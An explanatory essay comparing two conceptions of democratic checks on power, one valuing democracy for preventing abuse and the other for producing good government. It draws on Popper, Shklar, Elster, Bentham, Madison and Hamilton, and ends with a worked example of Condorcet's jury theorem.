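# Preventing abuse or producing good government: two conceptions of democratic checks on power

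## What it means to value democracy for preventing abuse or for producing good government

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* defines democracy roughly as a way of making group decisions in which the members have some kind of equality at an essential stage, most often an equal vote for the people who will govern. This definition does not settle whether democracy is good, and people who think it is give different reasons. Some value it for preventing abuse, because elections, courts, a free press and an organised opposition make it hard for anyone to seize public power, use it for private ends and keep it. Others value it for producing good government, because they expect governments that answer to voters to pass better laws, build the clinics and roads that people need and correct their mistakes sooner.

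The *preventive conception* is the view that democracy is valuable mainly because it stops, limits or removes abusive rulers. The *promotional conception* is the view that democracy is valuable mainly because it produces good decisions, public goods and capable government. The two differ in emphasis, since hardly anyone denies that democracy can do some of each. If careful research found that the laws of democracies were on average no wiser than those of well-run autocracies, it would undermine most of the promotional case for democracy but little of the preventive case, so long as democracies still removed abusive rulers more reliably.

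The political theorist Samuel Bagg takes nearly this position. In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), he finds the critics who document voters' ignorance more convincing, so far, than the defenders who claim that large groups are wise. He defends democracy anyway, arguing that its institutions keep elites from "capturing" the state, "even if ordinary people are as politically incompetent as critics claim". In another paper, *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, he calls democratic institutions the least dangerous of the available political orders.

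### Two ways for an emergency vote to go wrong

In the first week of an epidemic, ministers might ask a legislature for ninety days of emergency powers to close workplaces, forbid gatherings, requisition buildings and spend money without a prior vote. Members would have to decide before they knew how bad the disease would be or what the ministers would do with the powers.

| | Ministers would use the powers well | Ministers would use the powers against their opponents |
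|---|---|---|
| The legislature says yes | The epidemic slows | Wrongful action: police break up opposition meetings on health grounds |
| The legislature says no | Wrongful inaction: people die whom a quarantine would have saved | The legislature has stopped an abuse |

*Wrongful action* is a harmful decision that goes ahead, and *wrongful inaction* is a beneficial decision that someone blocks or nobody ever takes. The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), based on what he calls public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to policy debates. A democracy commits a "false negative" when it overlooks a policy that those reasons support, and a "false positive" when it adopts a policy prompted only by a factional interest. He argues that elections mainly guard against false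 negatives, because candidates compete to find proposals that people will back. To guard against false positives, a society needs to let people who suspect that a faction has got its way challenge the decision with some prospect of success. Pettit compares the role of elections to an author's and the role of such challenges to an editor's. He finds both in Polybius's account of republican Rome, where consuls ran the government and tribunes could veto what they did.

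Preventive thinkers tend to fear wrongful action and promotional thinkers wrongful inaction, but there are exceptions. Honest ministers might close the wrong workplaces and ruin a town for no benefit, which is wrongful action without any abuse of power. Ministers might also withhold medicine from districts that voted against them, which is wrongful inaction that a preventive thinker would still count as abuse.

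### Other names for the contrast

Some alternatives to the labels "preventive" and "promotional" draw a slightly different distinction. David Held, in *The Development of Liberal Democracy*, contrasts "protective" with "developmental" democracy, terms C. B. Macpherson also used. Protective democracy is based on the assumption that people pursue their own interests, so only accountable institutions can prevent domination by others. This is close to the preventive conception. In developmental democracy, political participation is both an end in itself and a means of forming active, informed citizens. That differs from good government, since a country could have such citizens and still have bad hospitals.

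In *The "Negative" Virtues of Democracy*, a post on his blog, the legal scholar Michael Dorf distinguishes between positive and negative functions of democracy, terms he borrows from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The positive function is good government, in which lawmakers respond to majorities and legislate in the public interest. Dorf says that people in mature democracies judge their politics by this standard, and he thinks they take for granted the negative function, which is "to avoid periodic anarchy". When an autocrat dies, rivals may fight over the succession, and where no democratic test of legitimacy exists, people benefit from backing the winner. Dorf's example is the Somali warlords who supported the Islamists one month and pledged loyalty to an Ethiopian-backed government the next. He contrasts them with Americans during the disputed presidential election of 2000, for whom civil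 war was a subject for a satirical newspaper. Avoiding anarchy is a real virtue, but it is narrower than preventing abuse, because a country could do it while passing power peacefully from one corrupt government to another.

The political theorist Peter Stone draws a distinction closer to the contrast defined here. In *The Negative and the Positive Side of Democratic Institutional Design*, he describes negative design as trying to keep harmful influences out of the political process, and positive design as trying to make the process yield high-quality decisions. He takes the case for negative design from Jon Elster, who took it from Jeremy Bentham, but he thinks Elster overstates it, because nobody can carry out negative design coherently without at least a minimal positive vision of the process.

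The constitutional lawyer Nick Barber makes the same point in *Institutional Cures for Cognitive Ailments*, a review of Elster's book. A bribe clearly corrupts a jury, he observes, because everyone agrees what juries are for. People disagree about what legislatures are for, so they also disagree about what counts as a distortion. For example, a designer who wants calm deliberation will respond to the fear in the chamber during the epidemic by adding a cooling-off period. But fear may be the correct response to a lethal disease, and without some idea of what the vote should achieve, no one can tell whether the delay removes a distortion or creates one.

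The objection shows that a preventive thinker needs some standard of right and wrong in government, but not that the standard must be as comprehensive as a promotional thinker's. People who disagree bitterly about taxes and hospitals can agree that a minister who jails rivals under a health order has abused the office. Much of the preventive conception's appeal is that it requires so little agreement.

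### Three distinctions that cut across this one

Theorists also disagree about whether democracy has *instrumental* or *intrinsic* value. Ludvig Beckman explains in *Democracy* (2021) that its value is instrumental if it depends on a reliable connection to morally important outcomes, and non-instrumental if there is reason to value democracy for what it is, however it performs. The usual versions of both conceptions of democratic checks are instrumental, since they value democracy for outcomes such as fewer tyrants or better clinics. Bagg deliberately sets intrinsic value aside because critics who would trade equal votes for better results do not believe that equal votes matter in themselves, and he prefers to argue from premises they accept.

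But a concern with domination can be non-instrumental. Beckman reports the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that equal political influence is part of what it is for people to live as social equals, with as few relations of superiority and inferiority as possible. Someone who accepts this could object to ministers taking emergency powers without a vote even if the ministers would use them perfectly, because citizens would still be subordinate to people they had no equal say in controlling. This view resembles the preventive conception, but its defence doesn't depend on evidence about how often ministers misbehave.

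Despite the shared vocabulary, Berlin's *negative* and *positive liberty* are two ideas of what freedom is, whereas the preventive and promotional conceptions are two ideas of what democracy is good for. In Dorf's summary, negative liberty consists of rights against state interference with basic activities such as speech, movement and worship, and positive liberty is self-government. A ninety-day curfew reduces negative liberty, but a preventive thinker might accept it if the ministers apply it to friends and enemies alike and cannot extend it on their own authority. A promotional thinker might reject it because it would do nothing about the disease.

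Scholars also disagree over *minimal* and *demanding definitions* of democracy. Political scientists have long tended to define it as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. Pettit, in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), traces this definition from Joseph Schumpeter in 1942 to Adam Przeworski in 2010 and objects that the purely electoral sense of the word dates only from the mid-nineteenth century. He would define democracy by its goal of empowering ordinary people. Some definitions are still more demanding because they set conditions on the content of decisions. On Ronald Dworkin's, for example, a majority's decision is democratic only if it protects each citizen's standing as a full partner.

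Beckman insists that a definition of democracy gives reasons for using the word correctly, not for valuing democracy. How to define democracy and why to value it are also separate questions in practice. Bagg defends elections on preventive grounds starting from a fairly thin definition, while Pettit's concern with factional power leads him to a thick one. Testing the preventive conception against evidence requires a definition under which a democracy can still behave badly, and Dworkin's kind of definition rules this out. If a decree that persecutes a minority is undemocratic by definition, then democracy prevents persecution by definition too, and no evidence could count against the claim.

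### Four kinds of check

A *check* is any arrangement by which one actor can observe, block, punish or remove another who holds power. These four abilities work at different times and fail in different ways, as the emergency shows once the legislature has given its approval.

Observing comes first, because the other checks depend on knowing what officials are doing. A committee receives a copy of every order, and reporters stand outside the requisitioned buildings. This knowledge doesn't stop anything by itself. Blocking prevents a particular act, as when a court suspends the ban on gatherings or the law requires a committee's consent before ministers take over a factory. A *veto* is the power to stop a decision without the power to make one. Punishing comes after the act, as when prosecutors charge the official who sold requisitioned beds. Removing an official, through a vote of no confidence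 or a lost election, prevents all the decisions that official would have gone on to make in office, including ones that nobody foresaw.

Of the four, only blocking directly stops a good order along with a bad one. Punishment and removal let the first bad order through and rely on its author's fear of the consequences. This gives little protection when the harm is permanent, and even less when ministers can use the emergency to postpone the election. Fear can also cause wrongful inaction, if an official who expects prosecution for every error decides to close nothing.

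In *Counter-Democracy*, the historian Pierre Rosanvallon gives a related list of three "counter-powers" through which citizens organise their distrust between elections: oversight, prevention and judgment. These correspond roughly to observing, blocking and punishing. Removal by ballot is not a fourth because it belongs to the electoral system, which the counter-powers are supposed to support.

A check can work without anyone using it. In Pettit's example, a newspaper editor controls an article by rejecting or changing it, by being someone whose reaction the author anticipates, and by being able to intervene but choosing not to. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton similarly expected the American president's veto to have "a silent and unpercieved though forcible operation" on legislators who knew it was there. This makes checks hard to study. If a committee has never blocked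 an emergency order, counting blocked orders can't show whether the committee is useless or ministers dropped their worst drafts because of it.

### From the value to the institutions

Choosing institutions requires both a view of why democracy is valuable and a judgment about whether a given arrangement will prevent abuse or improve government in a particular country. Two people who share a conception of democracy's value can therefore favor opposite constitutions if they disagree about what the institutions will do.

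People who worry about abuse do not always want many vetoes. Rosanvallon uses the term liberal distrust for the attitude that favours them, and describes James Madison's aim as a weak government with suspicion built into it. He contrasts this with democratic distrust, which tries to hold officials to their promises and to the common good, and which may need a government strong enough to keep those promises. Bagg goes further and counts substantial discretionary state power, alongside competitive elections and universal suffrage, as one of three institutions that make it harder for elites to entrench themselves. A state that cannot act without everyone's consent poses no threat to its citizens but cannot help them against a landlord or a local boss. Even Elster, who emphasises preventing misrule, says in a passage that Barber quotes that judges have "no business overriding" a properly elected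 and organised legislature.

People who value democracy for preventing abuse can support checks other than blocking laws. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Stone proposes choosing citizens at random to make and enforce ethics standards for legislators, and thinks random selection contributes most by preventing corruption and domination. Such a panel would monitor legislators and punish violations, but it would not make laws or need to block them.

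A promotional thinker need not oppose vetoes either. Hamilton discusses the president's veto among the requirements for an *energetic* executive. Under the proposed constitution, the president could return a bill with objections, and it would become law only if two thirds of each house voted for it again. The veto's primary purpose was to let the president defend the office against a legislature that could otherwise strip away its powers one resolution at a time. Its secondary purpose was to improve laws. A promotional thinker can fully accept Hamilton's reasoning here, that the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the fewer errors from haste or shared passion should survive.

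Hamilton also addressed the objection that a power to prevent bad laws is a power to prevent good ones. He answered that constantly changing law was the greatest blemish of American government, and that stopping a number of bad laws would amply make up for losing a few good ones. His argument assumes that a veto will stop more bad laws than good ones, and that leaving things as they are is usually tolerable. This seems reasonable for an ordinary session of Congress. But in the first week of an epidemic, leaving things as they are means letting the disease spread, and someone who accepts Hamilton's reasoning for ordinary bills might still refuse to give anyone a veto over the quarantine.

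## The case for prevention

The case for the preventive conception has to stand without relying on the veto or any other particular device. Its defenders seldom set out the whole case in one place. Pieced together from their writings, it runs like this:

1. People agree more about what counts as abuse of power than about what counts as good government.
2. No procedure reliably selects good rulers.
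3. The worst abuses cost more than good policy gains.
4. So institutions should first limit the damage that rulers can do.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If a competitive examination could find wise and honest rulers, limits on them would mostly get in their way. And if the worst rulers did only slightly more harm than mediocre ones, a country might sensibly risk letting a gifted leader rule without limits.

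### What people can agree to avoid

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to defend democracy against totalitarianism. He wanted governments to aim at reducing suffering rather than increasing happiness, partly because he expected people to agree more easily on that goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his reason, which is that new ways of happiness are "theoretical, unreal things", whereas everyone knows misery from experience. The Harvard political theorist Judith Shklar took a similar position, which a profile on the history site Bunk describes as a wager that people might agree on what they want to avoid without sharing an account of the good.

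In *Securities Against Misrule* (2013), the social theorist Jon Elster goes further and declines to say what a good outcome is. He concedes that the natural way to judge a jury, an assembly or an electoral system would be to ask whether it tends to produce good outcomes. But that would require an agreed account of good outcomes and a reliable theory of which institutions produce them, and he thinks nobody has either. Philosophers offer several accounts with no clear way to choose among them, and social scientists offer too many theories. He guesses that the *Financial Times* printed dozens of explanations of the financial crisis within a few years, each put forward with complete certainty. He calls the combined problem "double indeterminacy".

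This lets politicians start from their own interests and search for a principle or statistical model that makes those interests look like everyone's. Elster cites a study of climate negotiations in which the cost of each fairness rule to the EU, Russia and the United States explained how strongly people thought each of them supported it. So he aims only to shield decisions from self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias, and then "let the chips fall where they may". He makes an exception for decisions that have a factually correct answer, such as a jury's decision about whether the defendant committed the crime.

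Barber doubts that anyone can spot a distortion in a legislature without a view of what legislatures are for, and makes the same complaint about prejudice. Decent people recognise racism as a prejudice because they already believe that everyone deserves equal concern. Many of them also think that a legislator *should* be partial to her own country's citizens, and only a moral view can distinguish that partiality from racism. In *Complacent and Conservative?* (2023), a defence of Shklar, Hall lists Michael Walzer among the critics who think a purely negative politics is impossible. People fear losing things because they value them, so a list of evils to avoid is partly a list of goods.

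A preventive thinker can accept all this, since the premise is only that people agree *more* about abuse. Disagreement about abuse itself is more damaging. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), the political scientist Adam Przeworski describes a French immigration law that he considers clearly racist and that more than 70 per cent of survey respondents supported. He finds the law repulsive but doubts that this makes it antidemocratic. Other cases are hard to classify even for people who share his values. Silvio Berlusconi in 2006 and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2014 made it possible or easier for citizens living abroad to vote. Each presented the change as an extension of political rights, and each obviously hoped to gain votes. Berlusconi's plan backfired and Erdoğan's worked, so we cannot tell from the motive or the result whether the reform was an abuse.

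Przeworski's solution is to keep to an electoral definition of democracy, which he calls the minimalist conception, and to ask only whether people remain free to choose and remove their governments. Vladimir Putin violated this standard when he made his removal from office impossible, but the French parliament did not violate it by passing a harsh law. People with opposed views on immigration can accept that test. However, a majority can persecute a minority and still pass it, as long as the majority remains willing to lose the next election. Shklar's test, whether officials are being cruel to people weaker than themselves, would condemn the persecution, but people will argue longer about how to apply it. The premise therefore seems right for flagrant cases such as secret killings and cancelled elections, but weaker when officials are more subtle.

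### Why not look for better rulers?

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complains that political philosophers from Plato to Marx have asked who should rule. Plato said the best people should, and Marx said the workers. Popper asks instead how a state can be set up so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Modern democracies do this by allowing a majority vote to dismiss the government.

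Popper drops the old question, "Who should rule?", because every answer gives somebody a right to rule, and whoever holds that right can still rule badly. The English revolutionaries of 1648–49 proclaimed the divine right of the people, and Oliver Cromwell soon used it to establish a dictatorship. The theory that the people should rule also runs into a paradox when the people vote for a dictator. Popper's theory avoids the paradox because it holds that the purpose of voting is to keep rulers removable, and that no majority, however large, may give that up. He thinks the Athenians understood this. They could ostracise a popular leader, banishing him as a precaution without trying him or considering him guilty of anything.

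Popper's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987) recognizes only two forms of state, distinguished by whether people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. Where they can, it argues, it doesn't matter who rules. A government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content.

Elster looked for ways to select good decision makers and found little that worked. In cross-voting, which some divided communities have tried, each group chooses its rival's representatives, in the hope that both will pick moderates. But Barber notes in his review that voters can instead choose their rivals' least competent candidates. Lawyers who try to remove biased jurors do no better. Clarence Darrow wanted older jurors because he found them more charitable, while another prominent defence attorney wanted young ones because he found them more tolerant.

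The American political scientist William Riker had a mathematical reason for doubting that elections reveal what the people want. Suppose three voters rank three candidates:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Adams | Brown | Clark |
| Voter 2 | Brown | Clark | Adams |
| Voter 3 | Clark | Adams | Brown |

Majority votes can form a cycle in which Adams beats Brown, Brown beats Clark, and Clark beats Adams, each by two votes to one. If two candidates face each other first and the winner then meets the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the winner, even when everyone votes honestly. Such cycles don't arise in every election. According to Thomson's *The Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (2007), Riker accepted that an electorate may sometimes express a rational collective opinion. But Riker denied that anyone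 can count on this, so he located democracy's value in the liberties that open political competition protects.

This argument may also undermine the case for elections as a check on abuse. If votes can't identify a good ruler, it is unclear why they should identify a bad one, and dismissing rulers at random gives them no reason to behave well. Thomson reports that Gerry Mackie, who wrote a long refutation of Riker, raises a related concern. Mackie warns that if democracy is irrational and fraudulent, people might conclude that those with energy and intelligence should impose their own idea of the public interest.

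Popper's partial answer is that voters can judge a record more easily than a promise. He admits that voters often misjudge, but says people who have lived under a party's rule are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. A second, mathematical answer is that majority preferences can cycle only among three or more options, so a choice between keeping and dismissing a government can't produce a cycle. Voters come close to facing that choice when only two parties can win.

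Neither answer solves the problem that a government can please voters and still commit abuses. It can keep a majority content by mistreating a minority, or by delivering growth while it takes control of the courts. Przeworski cites evidence from Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik that people may tolerate breaches of democratic norms in exchange for outcomes they value. Removal therefore works as a check only if enough voters will give up something they like to vote the government out.

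This premise requires only that a country should expect to get a bad ruler sooner or later, which can be true even if elections are useful for selecting rulers. Promotional thinkers can reasonably say that Popper asks for too much reliability, because even a procedure that selects rulers only slightly better than chance might be worth having. But Elster considered calling his book *Bentham against Condorcet* because he thought Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known proof that large groups can find right answers, had little relevance to actual decisions.

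### How much worse the worst is

Shklar called her position the *liberalism of fear*. It begins from a greatest evil, cruelty and the fear it causes, rather than from a greatest good as other theories do. Hall quotes her definition of cruelty as the deliberate infliction of pain, mainly physical and secondarily emotional, by the strong on the weak to achieve some end. The cruelty she worried about comes mainly from governments, because they have soldiers, police and prisons. She wanted the prohibition on cruelty to be the basic norm of liberal politics, with only one exception, for cruelty necessary to prevent greater cruelties.

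Popper gave a more general reason for weighing harms above benefits. He thought pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pain is one person's and the pleasure is another's. He also thought people could be more certain about the harms. He wrote that the goodness of democracy "may be doubtful" but the evil of dictatorship is not, and that even a benevolent dictator would take away everyone else's responsibility for their own affairs.

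Government inaction also causes pain, which weakens this argument. Popper's list of urgent miseries includes poverty, unemployment and disease along with war and national oppression. People who die because a legislature refused to allow a quarantine have suffered, not just missed out on some pleasure. If suffering matters most, a state too weak to run a hospital may be as bad as one that jails its critics, so the asymmetry between pain and pleasure does not show that abuse is worse than neglect.

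Critics to Shklar's left make a similar complaint. According to Hall, Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester think the liberalism of fear reduced political morality to a minimum and helped to stifle redistributive politics. Hall replies that they have overlooked her concern with intimidation and inequality, and that anyone who sees politics from the side of the weak will condemn existing institutions on many grounds. He adds that minimising public cruelty seems unambitious mainly to people who have never been at the mercy of unconstrained officials. This is a good defence of Shklar, but it makes her a less useful ally for anyone who wants to do little beyond restraining the state, because her position, like Bagg's, requires a state strong enough to protect weak people.

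Another argument for the premise does not require comparing pains with pleasures. Voters can reverse an ordinary bad policy, but if a government makes itself irremovable, they lose the means of correcting all its later mistakes, including neglect. Przeworski calls the corresponding merit of elections *precaution*. Supporters of a competent government that breaks the rules can keep the policies they like now, but they will be unable to remove that government when it becomes incompetent. The harms of tyranny, then, include later failures in ordinary services, such as decades of bad hospitals. This gives people who want democratic checks to produce good government a reason to care about prevention too. However, the argument covers only abuses that entrench the abuser, and it does not show how likely those are.

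### Putting limits first

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, worked out in unusual detail how a country might limit the damage done by its rulers. In 1822 he became friends with Hassuna D'Ghies, a diplomat from Tripoli, in what is now Libya. The Pasha who ruled Tripoli had come to the throne through a civil war with his brother, and he had arbitrary power over his subjects' lives and property. Bentham wrote a constitutional charter for the country as part of a project he called *Securities against Misrule*.

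Kaino (2009) explains in *Bentham's Concept of Security in a Global Context* that Bentham classified misrule by its victims. Killing, confinement and banishment harm identifiable people, while wasting public money or starting an unnecessary war harms people who cannot be individually identified. Suppressing political discussion harms both the person silenced and everyone who might have benefited from listening.

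Bentham's remedy for all of it was publicity. He reasoned that the more people learn about one act of oppression, the more may disobey or resist when the ruler attempts another. He called everyone who took notice of what the government did the *public opinion tribunal*. They would collect evidence of misrule, pass judgment, and punish or reward. Their penalties ranged from insulting songs to obstructing taxes and withdrawing all obedience. Bentham thought that in a representative democracy, the editor of the leading newspaper mattered more to this work than anyone except the prime minister. Conditions for newspapers were harder in Tripoli, where he planned to use the existing judges and 3,000 mosques to make the charter effective.

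The charter would have protected people against secret confinement, secret killing, injurious banishment, religious persecution and the misuse of their private papers, and it guaranteed appeals to public opinion. Bentham had to explain why a despot would agree to this. He pointed out that the Pasha lived on a tax on crops, and that farmers who expect to be robbed do not invest in their land. A meeting of elected representatives could also ratify the Pasha's choice of heir and so prevent another civil war. These are sensible reasons for a ruler who wants to be rich and is confident of surviving, but they are weaker if he expects honest newspapers to bring him down.

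Elster adopts Bentham's preventive method but leaves out the goal it served, the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Bentham wrote in 1789 that the rules of an assembly have an end "of a negative character", which is to prevent whatever might stop members from using their liberty and intelligence. He wanted this for the sake of the greatest happiness, under which Philip Schofield's *Utility and Democracy* lists four ends: abundance, subsistence, security and equality.

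Bentham relied on publicity, whereas Elster's method is more complicated and has three main tools. *Ignorance* keeps facts from decision-makers, as when a court withholds a defendant's criminal record from the jury. *Secrecy* keeps facts about decision-makers from others, and *publicity* reveals them. The secret ballot stops bribery because a voter can't prove to a buyer how she voted. Secrecy has to be compulsory, or the buyer will pay her to vote openly, and voters in Colombia have got round it by photographing their ballots with mobile phones. For ordinary legislatures Elster prefers publicity, which makes it harder for members to enrich themselves.

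Publicity can also help people intimidate legislators. In 1641 opponents of the Earl of Strafford posted the names of fifty-nine members of Parliament who had voted against condemning him, and attendance began to fall. In the French constituent assembly of 1789, radicals demanded roll-call votes to frighten their opponents. Elster concludes that an assembly writing a constitution may need secrecy.

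His examples also suggest that his scepticism about predicting which institutions will produce good outcomes need not extend to predicting which will prevent bad ones. The causal chain from a secret ballot to fewer bribes for voters is short enough to check, unlike the chain from an electoral system to national prosperity.

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, was less willing than Bentham to rely on the public. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether the power was held by one person or many, and whether or not they were elected. Critics of the proposed constitution complained that it mixed the three powers, for example by letting the president veto bills. Madison answered that the branches could share in each other's work, as long as the people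 who held the whole power of one branch did not also hold the whole power of another.

*The Federalist 51* explains how to keep the branches separate. Madison thought elections were the primary control on government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Each branch would need the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members would need a personal motive to do so. An ambitious senator who defended the Senate's powers would then be protecting the public, even if he didn't mean to. Officials don't have to be virtuous for this design to work, but they do have to care more about their own branch than about allies in another, which is harder to assume once a party controls both.

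The same essay contains the best objection to putting limits first. Madison says that one must first enable the government to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. A government without a working police force or treasury has little power to limit, and its people may be suffering from bandits. Hall answers on Shklar's behalf that her liberalism can accept order and protection as conditions for enjoying anything else. Putting limits first then means giving them priority when they conflict with enabling the government. Designers should build a state that can act, but refuse it further powers if nobody could stop their misuse. This rule is defensible but much less simple than the slogan of limiting damage.

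### Valuing the vote itself

The economist Friedrich Hayek stated the instrumental version of this view in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he described democracy as a means of safeguarding internal peace and individual freedom. He thought it could fail even at this, and said that some autocracies had allowed more cultural and spiritual freedom than some democracies. If another arrangement protected peace and freedom better, Hayek would have had no reason to prefer elections.

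Przeworski values elections for more than preventing tyranny. In earlier work he defended minimalism on grounds close to Popper's, and he still lists precaution and peace among the merits of elections. Peace depends on losers being willing to wait for the next election. Americans who thought the presidential election of 2000 a disaster, and that of 2004 a worse one, could still hope for 2008. But in the 2024 essay he says that on the minimalist conception the value of democracy is "intrinsic", because it lies in the capacity of citizens, as a collective, to choose who governs them. That view fits the preventive conception only in part, since a procedure that always removed tyrants but ignored voters' wishes would meet Hayek's criterion but not Przeworski's.

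### Removal or veto

People who accept the whole argument still disagree about which check to rely on most. Popper wanted voters to be able to dismiss a government cleanly, so he opposed proportional representation, under which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. This system tends to increase the number of parties and make coalition governments inevitable. He thought this weakened voters' power to remove a government in three ways. Voters don't expect any party to win outright, so they don't see the result as a verdict against anyone. Coalition partners can blame each other for what the government did. And a large party that loses its majority can often recruit a small one and keep in office a leader whom the voters have rejected.

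Power-sharing also gives a small party influence over the government far out of proportion to its votes, because it can threaten to bring the government down. Popper objected to such a partner, even though it might restrain the government, because it made the government harder to hold responsible. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", on which a government with a majority answers for everything it did and failed to do.

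Popper's preferred system doesn't reliably let voters assign blame or remove a government. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the United States, one of his two models, one party seldom controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, so voters there also have difficulty assigning blame. Constituency elections can also protect an unpopular government. If it wins 40 per cent of the vote in every district and two opposition parties win 30 per cent each, it keeps every seat although most people voted against it. Przeworski, who cares as much as Popper about removing governments, notes that the average number of effective parties in Western Europe rose from three in 1970 to four in 2020, apparently without bad consequences.

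Bentham also preferred exposing and removing officials over blocking their decisions. According to Elster's chapter on him, he opposed constitutions that restrict majority rule. Madison deliberately built in such restrictions, and Shklar agreed with him, calling for the "constant division and subdivision of political power". Riker thought that concentrating power in one institution would undermine the liberties he valued, although he described elections as a popular veto on officials. Hayek came to fear unlimited majorities so much that in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he proposed a separate assembly, with members serving fifteen-year terms, to make general rules that the governing assembly could not break.

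Voters' power to remove a government protects a majority that has turned against its rulers. It does much less for a small religious group whose mistreatment the majority enjoys, or for someone whom ministers imprison in the first month of a five-year term. A veto can help these people if its holder is willing to use it and the ministers cannot easily replace him. But the more secure a veto holder is, the less he resembles a ruler Popper would accept. A judge with life tenure who can strike down any emergency order may stop a persecution, but voters cannot dismiss her if she strikes down a quarantine.

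## The case for good government

In an epidemic, a court can strike down an abusive order, but it takes a working government to find beds, pay nurses and tell people the truth about the disease. Promotional thinkers have three reasons to expect democracies to do this work well, and rejecting one doesn't require rejecting the others. First, citizens who govern themselves can act together on a large scale. Second, they collectively know things that no small group of rulers knows. Third, governing makes them better citizens or lets them treat one another as they should.

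### The capacity to act

In *Democracy as Collective Agency*, the classicist Josiah Ober argues that the Greek word *demokratia*, from *demos* (the people) and *kratos* (power), meant "the people's capacity to do things" rather than majority rule, the usual translation. He bases this on a comparison with other Greek names for regimes. The first half of *oligarchia*, for instance, means "the few" and so indicates how many people rule, but *demos* isn't a number. Ober grants that *demos* could mean the poorer majority and *kratos* could mean domination, but he thinks that in this compound they meant the whole citizenry and its ability to act. He had made the same case in *The original meaning of "democracy"* (2008).

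Other scholars dispute both halves of the translation. Sutton (2025), in *What Should We Call a Bad Democracy?*, points out that *demos* could refer either to everyone or to a majority distinct from the elite, so *demokratia* could be a compliment or a complaint. McGuire (2021), in *What's Wrong with Democracy?*, takes *kratos* to be the power that comes from winning an argument, a lawsuit or a battle, which lasts only as long as the winner can keep demonstrating it. Daniela Cammack (2022) also connects *kratos* with victory in a contest, and concludes that *demokratia* meant the forceful predominance of the common people over the rest of the community, including officeholders and political leaders. Her reading suits the preventive conception better than Ober's does, since it defines democracy as ordinary people restraining officials.

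The history of Athens gives Ober better evidence than etymology, which cannot settle what democracy is good for. He argues that the Athenians used their institutions more to collect and apply useful knowledge than to add up preferences. They developed these institutions over six generations, in competition with other city-states, and became rich and powerful enough to survive crises that ruined their rivals. One case is enough to show that popular government is feasible, as he says in *The Meaning of Democracy in Classical Athens* (2017), but it is weak evidence that democracy caused the success. Athens also collected tribute from subject cities and mined silver with slave labour, and Ober condemns its imperial arrogance and slavery.

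Alexander Hamilton also wanted capacity, but in one person's hands. In *Federalist 70* (1788), he called energy in the executive "a leading character in the definition of good government". He argued that a country needs it to repel attacks, administer the laws steadily, protect property, and secure liberty against ambition, faction and anarchy. In his view, a weak executive did not guarantee freedom. He recalled that the Roman republic often took refuge in a dictator, sometimes against foreign invaders and sometimes against individuals trying to become tyrants.

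Hamilton's opponents wanted several people to share executive power, partly for safety. In a passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *In His Own Words*, Hamilton replied that a single executive would be safer, because a small group can combine its influence behind an artful leader, whereas one person alone will be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected". If he was right, a single president is both more capable and easier to check. But a king can also be energetic, so Hamilton's argument supports democracy only if elections direct the executive's energy towards what the public needs.

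Nick Barber, the constitutional lawyer who reviewed Elster, extends the argument from the executive to the whole constitution. In *The Principles of Constitutionalism* (2018), he contrasts *negative constitutionalism*, the demand for limited government, with *positive constitutionalism*, which aims at a strong state able to serve its people. He thinks a state exists to advance its people's well-being, and that constitutional principles should help it do so. For example, he explains the separation of powers in terms of efficiency, because legislatures, governments and courts look after different aspects of the common good and so need different skills, staff and procedures.

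In their *Book Review* (2020), Francisco Urbina and Clemente Recabarren accept that this explains why the branches differ, but argue that it doesn't explain why each should be politically independent of the others. When a president takes control of the courts, people protest because they fear tyranny, and they are right to protest even if the courts keep their staff and procedures and work as fast as before. This is a good objection, because a hospital also has departments with different skills, and nobody thinks its surgeons need political independence from the director.

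Constitutional lawyers also disagree about how much difference Barber's argument makes. In *Positive and Negative Constitutionalism and the Limits of Universalism*, Adrienne Stone and Lael Weis (2021) welcome his reminder that constitutions enable as well as restrict, but they don't think it corrects a widespread mistake. The article *Courts, Constitutionalism, and State Capacity* supports Barber's diagnosis, finding that modern constitutional theory is almost exclusively concerned with controlling public power.

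### What a large group can know

Capacity is of little use to people who choose the wrong policy. The best-known argument that large groups choose well comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. He made four assumptions:

1. There are two options, and one of them is correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote.
2. Each voter has the same chance of picking the correct option, and it is better than one half.
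3. The voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
4. Everyone votes for the option that he or she believes to be correct.

Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one voter. Its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

Take 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so we work out the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, for every *k* from 51 to 101, and add up the results:

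P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 0.84

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. On average, between 55 and 56 voters will be right, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct voters falls at least about one standard deviation below the average. This happens roughly 16 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

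| Number of voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 55% | 57% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | 99.9% |
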